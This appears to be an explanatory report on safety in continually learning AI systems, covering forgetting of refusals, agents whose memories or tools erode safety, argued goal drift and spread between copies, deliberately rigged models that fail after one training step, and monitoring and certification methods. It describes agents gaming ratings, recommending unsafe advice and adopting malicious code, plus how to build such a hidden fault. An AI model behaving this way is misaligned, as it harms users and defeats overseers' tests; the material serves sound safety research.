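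| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The improvement came from more than training on less data or taking smaller steps. Training on a random 20% of the data helped much less, and so did shortening the long gradients instead of leaving out the examples that produced them (31.2% on Qwen2.5). On average, the selected data did not make the models worse at the new tasks, but the method needed 51% more computation. The results also varied widely between stages, especially for LLaMA-3.1, so an average over stages can hide an unsafe version.

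### Learning from the model's own answers

How much an update erodes earlier abilities depends on the training method as well as the data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers it is given, while in on-policy reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards for its own answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on a small language model learning maths, science questions and tool use, and on a robot controller learning to pick up a can. When both methods reached the same skill at the new task, reinforcement learning left earlier abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning often damaged them.

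The likely reason is that most tasks have many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the model's existing behaviour. Suppose any even number is correct, and the model outputs 4 with probability 40%, 2 with probability 10% and an odd number otherwise. If reinforcement learning scales up the correct answers in proportion to their original probabilities, the model outputs 4 with probability 80% and 2 with probability 20%. If a labeller always writes 2, supervised training instead pushes the model towards outputting 2 every time. Both models are always right, but the second is further from the original. The standard measure of this distance, KL divergence, is ln 2 (about 0.7) for the first model and ln 10 (about 2.3) for the second.

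Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, whichever training method they used, and 71% in language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the image experiment, so limiting the size of a weight change gives weak assurance that old behaviour has survived.

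Two further tests support this explanation. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A model given supervised training on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model forgot even less.

This is encouraging for production loops like Cursor's, which use almost entirely on-policy data. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured general abilities, not refusals, and refusals may behave differently. When Bach and colleagues penalised KL divergence from the safety-trained model, attack success on Qwen2.5 fell only from 36.7% to 33.5%. On-policy training also doesn't correct a bad reward, which the model may satisfy by learning to deceive.

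### Agents that change through memory and tools

An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without any change to its weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a programming agent that writes summaries of strategies that worked and reads them before later tasks. After three rounds of ordinary software repairs, the agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code had risen from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the summaries as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

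An agent can also learn unsafe behavior from a memory of actions that earned good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and their ratings. In one case, reassurance and deep breathing had earned good ratings, and the agent recommended them to a user who had been shot. Several leading models chose the unsafe action in more than 60% of cases, but none of the models did so without the memory. Shao and colleagues invented the records to create a conflict between past ratings and safety, so the figures do not show how often such conflicts arise in practice.

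Memory can change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent stayed stable for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. By contrast, models that retrained their weights on programming tasks they had set themselves became less safe gradually over 200 steps. A monthly test might catch a gradual decline in time, but a single bad lesson can change an agent's behaviour the day after a test.

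Agents can also change by acquiring tools. In 25 cases, an agent first wrote a tool for a harmless task and could then reuse it where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the runs were unsafe. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the best model rejected only 7.3% of them. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised this to 69.0%. These tests show that agents often adopt unsafe tools and code, but they do not compare an agent before and after learning, so they are weaker evidence of erosion than the memory experiments.

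Even reorganising an agent's steps can make it refuse less often. An automatic search for a better programming workflow selected one that produces three solutions and combines them. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured more detailed solutions, and the harmful ones were often more detailed.

### Changes in weights and changes in text

Developers can often choose whether an agent stores what it learns in its weights or as text, and the choice affects how easily people can find and fix a problem.

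| | Weights | Text memory |
|---|---|---|
| Can people read the change? | Not directly; researchers can find some changes by comparing internal features | Yes, but an entry's effect may not be obvious |
| Can they undo it? | Restoring an old checkpoint also removes everything useful learned since | They can delete single entries, if they know which ones matter |
| Can they limit it? | Repeated updates can take the model arbitrarily far from the tested version | They can cap the memory's size and leave the weights alone |
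| Can it spread? | An update reaches every user of the new version | Anyone with access to the files can copy them, and agents may share them |

Text is usually safer, but less so than the table might suggest. A reviewer would probably approve "A customer who got a refund gave five stars" because it is true and looks harmless. A memory of useful advice about software repairs caused the programming agent to lose nearly half its refusals, even though its weights had not changed. A size limit on the memory would not necessarily have prevented this.

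Text can be clearly worse than weights in only one respect, which is that an agent can copy it more easily. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, and the agent can copy files and start new agents, it can reproduce its acquired personality without access to any weights. Memories can also be stored as neural activity instead of text, and may then be as hard to read as weights.

### The argument that goals could change after release

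In 2026, some AI safety researchers argued that continual learning could change an agent's goals as well as its habits. They describe three ways this might happen:

- The agent's work trains it. Developers can choose training tasks that encourage good behaviour, but a job rewards whatever gets the job done. An agent that works in sales may become more manipulative, as human salespeople sometimes do.
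- The agent reflects on its goals. Planning involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, and the agent may start to ask this about its larger goals. It might replace many ordinary values with one simple principle, as some people do when they adopt utilitarianism. In a chatbot without memory, such conclusions disappear when the chat ends, but a continual learner could keep them.
- Goals spread between copies. If agents share memories or weight updates, one agent's goals could reach the others. Goals that involve influencing future copies might spread most, because agents with those goals would try to spread them.

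The proposed mechanisms could reinforce one another. For example, an agent might pick up a bad tendency during deployment, turn it into a general goal through reflection, and pass it on.

The same researchers argue that safety work would lose the advantage of coming last. Developers can now correct a model's behaviour after it has learned most of its skills, then test the result and release it unchanged. With continual learning, the model would keep learning after its safety training, which can undo that training. Tests before release would also be a weaker guide to how an agent behaves with months of memories, because it is hard to invent a realistic history in which each event follows from earlier ones. Removing dangerous knowledge from the original training data would help less too, because the agent could learn it later. A malicious user could supply it one piece at a time, which is harder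 to detect than a whole dataset.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Fine-tuning experiments have directly shown that later training can undo safety training, and the memory experiments have shown that ordinary work can weaken refusals. Both measured answers to test questions, not lasting goals. The claim about reflection is a forecast, and its proponents acknowledge that other researchers disagree. The claim about copying has only indirect support. Some chatbots have persuaded users to post prompts that recreate a persona elsewhere, but people had to do the copying.

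The proponents also doubt that companies will soon publicly release agents whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable. They think such agents are more likely to appear inside AI companies or as open models, although competition could push companies to release them more widely.

They also see benefits. Readable memories would show monitors what an agent has learned as well as what it is currently doing. Developers could correct a mistake soon after it appeared in use. An honest agent that remembered its past actions could also explain them better.

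Chan suggests a more ambitious solution in which a learning method would protect a core of good values while everything else changed. The idea is inspired by the way people readily revise everyday beliefs but keep their fundamental values. Such a method might avoid much of the problem. Existing methods such as EWC and replay might be a starting point, but researchers would still have to make sure that the protected values were the right ones.

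## Whether tests of one version say anything about the next

Full testing takes time, so developers who frequently update a model would like to rely partly on tests of the previous version. In principle, one small update can invalidate any result from testing a model's answers. Most updates change much less, and developers can limit the change further, but missed faults and small losses still add up over many releases.

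### Networks that give the same answers but update differently

Most safety tests are black-box tests, which examine a model's answers but not its weights. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) ask in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* what such tests can establish about a model that somebody will later train further. They start from a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question and an answer the model must not give to it, and define two properties:

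- Static alignment means that the model gives none of the forbidden answers.
- Post-update alignment, for a given set of training data, means that the model still gives none of them after one training step on those data, whatever the size of the step.

Post-update alignment is a minimal requirement, since real updates usually take many steps. Yet Bakman and colleagues prove that no black-box test can establish it, even with unlimited questions. A network's answers depend on the combined effect of its layers, so many different sets of weights give identical answers. But a training step changes the weights in each layer separately, so the same step can affect those sets very differently.

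Two tiny networks show how this works. Each scores a request and complies if the score is above zero. The score is the sum of two hidden units' activations, each multiplied by an output weight.

| | Plain network | Rigged network |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for an ordinary request | 1 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| Activations for a harmful request | 0 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
| Output weights | 1 and −1 | 0.2 and −2 |
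| Score for an ordinary request | 1 | 1 |
| Score for a harmful request | −1 | −1 |
| Ordinary score after one training step | 1.31 | 3.91 |
| Harmful score after one training step | −1 | 1.5 |

Before the update, both networks comply with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, and their scores are identical. A developer then takes one training step to move the score for ordinary requests towards 2, using squared error and a step size of 0.1. In the rigged network, this raises the output weight of the first unit from 0.2 to 0.7. Harmful requests activate that unit as strongly as ordinary ones do, so their score rises by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the network complies. In the plain network, harmful requests don't activate the first unit, so the network still refuses them.

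The general proof uses the same trick. It writes the end of a network as a product of two weight matrices, W₂W₁, and replaces them with W₂A and A⁻¹W₁, where A is any invertible matrix. A and A⁻¹ cancel, so the network's answers stay the same, but the effect of a training step changes. Under mild conditions, an attacker can choose A so that one step on the chosen data makes the network give any forbidden answer the attacker wants. Bakman and colleagues show that a network with h hidden units can hide up to h − 1 forbidden answers that all appear after the same step.

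### Language models built to fail

Bakman and colleagues also built language models with this fault, starting from Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model to give good answers with its current weights but bad answers after one simulated update on 32 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They made separate versions for harmful requests, honesty and privacy. They trained the privacy version to withhold facts about fictitious authors until the update.

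The table shows the results for the rigged Llama models:

| Measure | Before the update | After one step on the 32 instructions | After one step on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 54.9% | 6.2% | 54.9% |
| Score on the hidden facts | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Tests before the update gave little warning. The rigged Mistral model gave 94.8% safe answers on AdvBench, compared with 85.2% for the original, but one training step on harmless data reduced this to 4.4%. The rigged Llama model still gave only 18.5% safe answers after 200 steps on the same data.

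Not every update triggered the fault. A step on different Alpaca instructions triggered it almost as strongly, but a step on school maths had little effect. In versions built for a step ten times as large, the maths step triggered it too. Versions built for a step one-tenth as large didn't work, because they gave many unsafe answers before any update.

These experiments show that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. The original Llama model gave 97.5% safe answers before the same step and 97.3% after it. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether the fault can arise naturally, and *LLM misalignment can be one gradient step away*, a blog post from the project, describes this as unlikely. The clearest danger is to a company that downloads a model from somebody who may have rigged it. For ordinary models, the gradual loss of refusals during harmless fine-tuning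 is better evidence of what to expect.

A company could apply a trial update and test the model again. This would catch some rigged models, but a tester who tried only the maths update would have passed the rigged Llama model. Ruling out the fault for every possible update requires looking at the weights.

### Certifying a region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) do this in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They prove that a model keeps a property throughout a region of weights, then keep every update inside that region:

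1. Train the model and choose a requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on the original task.
2. Give each weight an interval around its current value. Together, the intervals form a box that contains every combination of weights within them.
3. Calculate the worst possible accuracy in the box. The method passes the intervals through the network layer by layer, which gives a lowest and highest possible score for each answer. A test case counts as correct only if the right answer's lowest score beats every other answer's highest score.
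4. Widen the intervals as far as the requirement allows.
5. Train on the new data. Whenever a weight leaves its interval, move it back to the nearest end.
6. Before the next task, calculate a box for the task just learned and keep only its overlap with the earlier boxes. If there is no overlap, stop.

The guarantee depends only on the final weights, so it holds for any new data and any training method. It would protect the rigged network in the small example above. That network stops refusing harmful requests if its first unit's output weight goes above 0.4 while the other weights stay the same, so no certified box could include 0.7, the value that weight reached after the update.

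A box can also rule out good updates. In the earlier two-weight model of forgetting, ordinary requests score *a* and harmful ones score *a* + *h*, with *a* = 1 and *h* = −2. Any box must include the current *h* of −2, so it can guarantee refusals only if it keeps *a* at or below 2. Such a box excludes *a* = 4 and *h* = −5, although the model would still refuse harmful requests with those weights.

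The guarantee is also statistical, because the method measures accuracy on a sample. If the box is fixed before the sample is drawn, 10,000 independent cases give 95% confidence that the true worst-case accuracy is at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured one. Like any test result, the guarantee covers only cases like those in the sample.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small networks or small parts of larger ones:

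- For handwritten digits, they certified a whole image classifier with two convolutional layers and one dense layer.
- For photographs, they certified only a classifier attached to ResNet18, an older image model whose own weights they froze.
- For hate speech and the sentiment of reviews, they certified a single linear layer. Its inputs were embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from frozen language models.

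The requirement was always classification accuracy. A requirement such as "never helps with an attack" would be much harder to express and prove for a model that writes long answers.

The extra computation was modest. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to calculate the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet, an earlier method with guarantees.

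The loss of flexibility was more serious. In one digit experiment, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used examples from that task to decide in advance which weights to leave free, but developers often don't know what a model will have to learn next. The worst-case calculation also becomes more conservative as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers almost frozen, so a box for an entire large language model might allow very little learning.

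### Keeping the released file recoverable

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem that safety reviews and certificates refer to an exact file of weights, which an ordinary update replaces. Developers often release models in a compressed form that rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. If three neighbouring levels are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, every value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. The method lets each weight move only within the interval that rounds to its released value, and stores the changes in a separate file. Rounding the updated weights therefore gives back the released file exactly, and deleting the separate file undoes the update.

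Liu and colleagues used this method to write 83% to 99% of a set of new facts into published Qwen3 and Gemma models. They checked the rounding of every weight they were allowed to change, up to 24 billion in one model. Across all their runs, only two weights fell outside their intervals.

This keeps the certified version available, but it doesn't make the certificate valid for the updated model, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it does. In one of their series of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8.2 points after the first task, even though the released file was still fully recoverable. In another run, training had gone badly wrong, and moving every weight back into its interval left the model useless. These intervals are based on the rounding levels, so unlike a certified box, they come with no proof about the model's behaviour.

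The space for learning also runs out. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, each later update left 78% to 85% of the remaining space. Liu and colleagues estimate that such a model can learn a total of about 2.3 to 3.4 times what it learned from the first update. After that, the developer has to round the weights again, which creates a new file that needs its own tests.

### Small risks over many releases

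Without a guarantee that covers future updates, developers depend on the update gate to catch faults in each new version. Cursor's production loop takes about five hours, and a company that released a checkpoint after every such cycle would release 1,752 a year. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each has an independent 0.1% chance of passing the gate with a serious fault. This would be the case if 2% of checkpoints had such a fault and the gate missed 5% of those. The chance of at least one faulty release in a year would be

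1 − 0.999^1752 ≈ 83%.

To keep the yearly chance of a serious fault at 5%, the company would need a risk of about 0.003% per release, or one in 34,000. By the rule of three, showing this from its own record would take about 100,000 releases without such a fault, or 58 years at this pace.

Real releases are not independent, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and go through the same tests. If one passes with a fault, the next may well do so too. With a 0.1% risk for each release, the expected number of faulty releases is 1.75 a year whether or not they are independent. If they cluster, fewer years have any faulty releases, but there are more of them, on average, in the years that do.

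Releasing once a year would not necessarily reduce the risk to 0.1%, because a yearly update changes far more than a frequent one. Frequent releases also let a company replace a bad version within hours if somebody notices the fault. An unnoticed fault may persist, because the next version usually starts from the faulty version's weights.

### Gradual decline through "not much worse" tests

A model can also get steadily worse even if no single update has a serious fault. Developers often require only that a new version is not much worse than the current one, so that they can make the model cheaper or simpler. Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep in drug trials, where the standard of treatment can slip if each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last.

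Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same effect for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients a model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. In their simulations, a new version was acceptable if it was no more than 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

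One simulation proposed versions that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. If the original scored 90% on both, the true scores would be:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| 10 | 83.75% | 83.75% |
| 20 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Every version is acceptable compared with the one before it, but version 2 is already worse than the original on both measures. Comparing each new version with the original would stop the decline at version 2 and limit the total loss on either measure to 5 points, apart from testing errors. Further losses can occur at every update if each version is compared only with the latest one.

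But a fixed baseline doesn't protect later improvements. If the model's sensitivity and specificity both rose from 90% to 97%, a later version with 86% sensitivity and 91% specificity would still pass. When Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that alternately improved and declined, this policy performed worst, about as badly as approving every proposal.

They therefore recommend requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. In their simulations, this controlled bio-creep without greatly reducing approvals of good updates. With alternating proposals, however, comparing new versions only with the latest one gave the best average performance, because the tests were less strict.

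The recommended policies also limit errors due to chance. One allows an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds, or an error rate of roughly 1.3% per round. Spreading the same 0.2 bad approvals over 1,752 releases would allow an error rate of about 0.01% per release, so each test would need much more data.

These guarantees assume that the patients and the source of the data don't change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval rules for data that shift over time. Comparison with a fixed baseline may also fail if the model changes its own data. In an example constructed by Miller and colleagues, retraining leads to the worst possible model, yet each candidate would beat the first version on the newest records.

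### How repeated use wears out a test set

Feng and colleagues test each version only on newly collected data. Labelled cases are expensive, so many developers reuse the same test set. If they use the results to choose the next version, that version is no longer independent of the test set.

This can happen even if developers see only the scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers were decided by tossing coins, so no model can average more than 50% on new questions. A developer submits 101 models that guess at random, reverses the answers of any that score below 50%, and then combines all 101 by majority vote. The combined model will score about 60% on the test but will still average 50% on new questions.

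Had the developer chosen all the candidates in advance, a standard correction for the number of tests would be enough. It isn't enough when each result influences the next candidate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) solve this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by restricting what the developer learns. Their Thresholdout algorithm works as follows:

1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training data and on the test set.
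2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 percentage point plus some random noise, it reports the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, it reports the test accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A developer whose models perform equally well on the training and test sets learns almost nothing about the test set, so it can be reused many times. When a model has overfitted, the developer gets a corrected score, but this uses up some of the budget for corrections.

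Their other algorithm, SparseValidate, returns only pass or fail and stops after a set number of failures. A low limit on failures leaves relatively few possible sequences of results, which restricts how many ways a developer can adapt to the test set.

The table applies this reasoning and the Thresholdout formula to 1,752 tests. It shows how many test cases are enough for 95% confidence that no result overstates a model's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

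| What the developer learns | Test cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all candidates are fixed | 2,100 |
| Pass or fail, stopping after 3 failures | 6,200 |
| Pass or fail, stopping after 100 failures | 78,000 |
| Accuracy from Thresholdout, with a budget of 10 | 73 million |

These are worst-case guarantees, and much smaller test sets may work in practice. Still, judging by the figures, a release gate that reports only pass or fail can probably reuse its test set far more safely than one that publishes exact scores. Developers can diagnose failures on a separate set of cases.

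*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops this idea for smaller test sets. If developers learn only whether each update was approved, their possible sequences of updates form a branching tree that statisticians can account for in advance. Successive versions also tend to be similar because they share training data and methods.

The most reliable remedy is to replace the test cases. Deployment constantly produces new ones, but the tester needs a random sample whose outcomes the system has not influenced. A company that released every five hours and used 3,000 new cases each time would need about 5.3 million labelled cases a year, so it would probably have to reuse some.

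## Monitoring and limiting a system that keeps learning

If a system updates while in use, testers cannot examine every version in advance. Part of the assurance therefore has to come from the learning algorithm, from monitors that run alongside the system, and from limits on what the system may do.

### What low regret guarantees

Learning theory gives exact bounds on regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose a learner can follow any of N forecasting rules, known as experts. In each round it picks one at random, then sees every expert's loss, which lies between 0 and 1. The exponential-weights algorithm, or Hedge, starts with equal probabilities and updates them after each round. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) gives the rule, in which η is the learning rate:

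new probability of expert i = old probability × exp(−η × loss of i), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

After T rounds, the regret is at most ln N/η + ηT/8. The first term comes from not knowing at the start which expert is best, and the second from overreacting to single rounds. Choosing η = √(8 ln N/T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √((T/2) ln N), which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates from a standard textbook. With a million rounds and ten experts, the learner loses at most about 1,073 units more than the best expert. Setting this η requires knowing T in advance. Lowering the learning rate over time avoids that requirement, and *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N) for this method, or about 1,517 units in the same example.

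The bound holds even if an adversary picks the losses, so it needs no assumption that the future resembles the past. But it doesn't restrict when the extra losses occur, and it only limits the learner's losses relative to those of its best expert. If that expert fails in 5% of rounds, the learner may fail about 51,000 times in a million rounds.

A learner can even fail for a long time with almost no regret. Suppose that for 100,000 rounds, expert A is always right and expert B is wrong half the time. Then conditions change, and A is always wrong while B is always right. Hedge keeps following A until A's total loss catches up with B's, which takes 50,000 rounds. Each expert has then lost 50,000 units, and so has the learner. Its regret is about zero, although it has just made almost 50,000 mistakes in a row.

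The bound also grows with the size of the worst loss. If a rough ride counts as 1 and a crash as 1,000, the bound grows a thousandfold, to more than a million units, which allows over 1,000 crashes. The theorem also takes the losses as given. If a recommender's choices change its users, following an expert it ignored might have changed them differently and led to different losses, and regret does not measure that difference.

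### Alarms that stay valid under constant checking

Since the learning algorithm cannot guarantee acceptable performance at each moment, someone has to monitor it for failures. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable because they assume the data will be tested only once. A team that tests each day's new cases at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. If the team retests all the data so far after every case, the chance grows more slowly but eventually reaches 100%.

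*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tests an ordinary lower confidence bound on simulated data. The bound was designed to be wrong 10% of the time. It kept to that rate when checked once, but soon exceeded it when checked continuously. Splitting the 10% across all the checks restores the guarantee but makes the test weaker, because it ignores how much successive checks overlap.

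A more efficient method uses betting. Suppose the claim is that a system fails in at most 1% of cases. A monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1, then multiplies it by 5 after each failure and by 95/99 (about 0.96) after each success. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 95/99 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. If the rate is lower, the stake shrinks on average. In both cases, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The team can check after every case and sound the alarm at 20, and the lifetime risk of a false alarm stays within 5%. If the failure rate rises to 5% at the start of monitoring, the alarm comes after 73 to 112 cases on average.

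Many shifts in the data do no harm, and raising an alarm for each would be wasteful. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method therefore tracks the model's loss. It calculates an upper bound on the average loss before release and a lower bound on the average loss in use, which stays valid at every moment. The alarm sounds only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. In their tests on corrupted images of digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points of error, only moving the digits sideways, arguably the mildest corruption to a human eye, consistently triggered the alarm.

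The running average covers every case since monitoring began, so a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate for 10,000 cases and then a 25% rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average does not cross the 10% threshold until another 3,333 cases have passed, and allowing for statistical uncertainty makes the delay longer. Starting a new test at every case fixes this, but it replaces the lifetime guarantee with a limit on how often false alarms occur on average.

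The method needs true outcomes, though they may arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use fewer of them. Another model predicts the outcomes of many cases, and a few true outcomes are used to correct the average error in those predictions. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the predictions are, but the cases with true outcomes must be a random sample of current use. A lender does not have such a sample if it sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts.

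### Inputs that the model chose

A monitor can also check whether a model's stated uncertainty is right. Conformal prediction uses past errors to turn a single prediction into an interval. If a model has made 99 predictions on fresh cases and the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors. An interval that extends on either side of the prediction by the 90th smallest past error therefore contains the true value 90% of the time.

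A model's past errors are a poor guide to its error on a new case if the model chose that case. For example, a protein designer may train a model on measured proteins and then make the new protein with the highest predicted brightness. This procedure is especially likely to pick proteins whose brightness the model overestimates. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, and correct for it by weighting the past errors. An error gets more weight if the design procedure is more likely to pick its input, relative to how common that input was in the training data.

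The design procedure itself depends on the training data, which complicates the method. For each training case, the method leaves that case out, adds the new one with a candidate value for its brightness, and retrains the model. It then calculates how likely the retrained model would have been to pick the case left out. Repeating this for every candidate value shows which values belong in the interval. A developer with plenty of data can avoid the retraining by setting some cases aside before training and using only those to calculate errors.

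Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the interval contains the true value at least as often as promised, for any number of training cases and any model. The proof requires that:

- the training cases are independent draws from one source,
- the procedure never picks an input that the training data could not have contained, and
- the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

Chemistry satisfies the last condition, but people whose tastes change in response to recommendations do not. A system that has chosen its own data for several rounds also violates the first condition.

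In experiments with fluorescent proteins, the intervals contained the true value between 90% and 92.4% of the time, against a target of 90%, so they were hardly wider than necessary. However, when the procedure strongly favoured high predictions and had only 96 training proteins, many intervals covered the whole range of possible brightness. In a similar experiment with virus shells, the most aggressive setting produced infinitely wide intervals for more than 17% of designs. Intervals this wide don't help predict the outcome, but they are a useful warning, because a developer can stop a system from acting wherever its interval includes an unacceptable outcome.

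### A monitor that adapts to mild shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines this weighting with betting. Its monitor ranks each new error among the past ones and bets against the hypothesis that every rank is equally likely. If a hospital starts to see more young patients, the monitor gives more weight to past errors on young patients, so a mild change in who arrives doesn't trigger an alarm. If the errors are still unusual after this adjustment, the stake grows until it triggers one.

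A second monitor that tracks only the inputs helps identify the cause of an alarm. If both monitors raise an alarm, the patients have probably become too different from the earlier ones. If only the main monitor does, the same kind of patient now has different outcomes, perhaps because of a new strain of infection.

The WATCH monitor detected changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes more than three times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Both limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

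| Dataset | Cases before alarm, WATCH | Cases before alarm, Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The guarantee is weaker than it appears for a system that learns from its own effects. Prinster and colleagues found an error in their original theorem and corrected it by also assuming that each new case may depend on the values of earlier cases but not on their order. Their main test satisfies this added assumption automatically because it assumes that cases are independent. But if a recommender updates after every click and those updates influence the next click, the cases are not independent and their order matters.

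The monitor can also adapt to a shift that somebody should have noticed. If a news service drives moderate readers away, its remaining readers may be as predictable as before, and WATCH would then classify the change as mild. Fybish and Susnjak list a method, CB-PDD, meant to distinguish shifts caused by a model from shifts caused by outside events. An operator whose monitor tracks only prediction errors would also need a method of this kind.

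### When treatment hides the model's errors

Monitoring true outcomes is harder when doctors treat the patients whom a model flags, for example as at risk of sepsis. Monitoring only untreated patients can be misleading. They are mostly people the model rated low-risk, so the model's overall error rate among them can change merely because doctors start to trust it more.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, show that untreated patients are still usable if the monitor compares those with the same predicted risk. One of two assumptions must hold:

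- Among patients with the same prediction and the same other recorded details, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would fare untreated.
- Doctors do use information that the records lack, but the resulting bias stays constant over time.

Suppose 30% of patients with a certain score would develop sepsis without treatment, but doctors recognise and treat the sickest, so only 20% of the untreated patients develop it. The rate among the untreated then understates the whole group's risk without treatment by 10 points. If that rate later rises to 30% and the bias stays the same, the group's risk has risen to 40%. The monitor can detect the 10-point rise without knowing the size of the bias. But doctors who begin to suspect the model may rely more on their own judgment, which changes the bias while the model is deteriorating. In the worst simulated case, this reduced the chance of detection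 by 30%.

Doctors' trust in a model can also delay detection of its errors. In a simulation where doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, detection took much longer when the model had become wrong mainly about high-risk patients, because few of those patients remained untreated.

Continual retraining also delayed the median alarm by 80 patients after a large simulated shift. After a small shift, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, because retraining often repaired the model first. The absence of an alarm can therefore be a good sign, but only if the monitor's data are separate from the retraining data, as Feng and colleagues require.

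*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, compared six monitoring procedures with a naive one. In the simulation, a model predicted whether patients would return to hospital, and staff could offer them a follow-up appointment. The naive procedure ignored the effect of those appointments. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when the model deteriorated for all patients, but partly because appointments that kept patients out of hospital had already made the model's predictions look wrong. In other settings it was among the slowest.

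The most sensitive procedures checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any subgroup, rather than tracking average accuracy. Assigning appointments partly at random, to create a comparison group, sped up detection when the model became wrong about patients who got an appointment, because more patients then had one. But it slowed detection when the model became wrong about those who didn't.

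### Limits that hold whatever the system learns

An alarm comes only after some failures have happened, so if a single failure is unacceptable, the system needs limits that block dangerous actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design called the Simplex architecture. A learning controller normally drives the machine, a monitor checks its behaviour, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when necessary.

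A car approaching a stationary obstacle illustrates what can be proved about such a design. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the deceleration that the brakes can always deliver. The car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so its state counts as safe if d is at least that large. Every tenth of a second, the monitor calculates what d and v would be at the next check if the learning controller accelerated as hard as possible. If that state would be safe, the learning controller may act. Otherwise, the verified controller brakes fully.

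With this check in place, a car that starts in a safe state never hits the obstacle. The learning controller acts only when the check has confirmed that the next state will be safe. When the car brakes instead, its stopping distance shrinks by at least the distance it travels, so it remains safe. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the learning controller, so it holds after every update.

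The proof relies on the obstacle not moving towards the car, the sensors being accurate, the takeover being immediate and the brakes delivering a deceleration of b. At 20 metres per second, with b = 8 and a maximum acceleration of 3 (both in metres per second squared), the learning controller may keep control until the car is about 28 metres from the obstacle. If ice halves the braking, the proof is still correct, but its assumption about the brakes is false and the car hits the obstacle at more than 13 metres per second.

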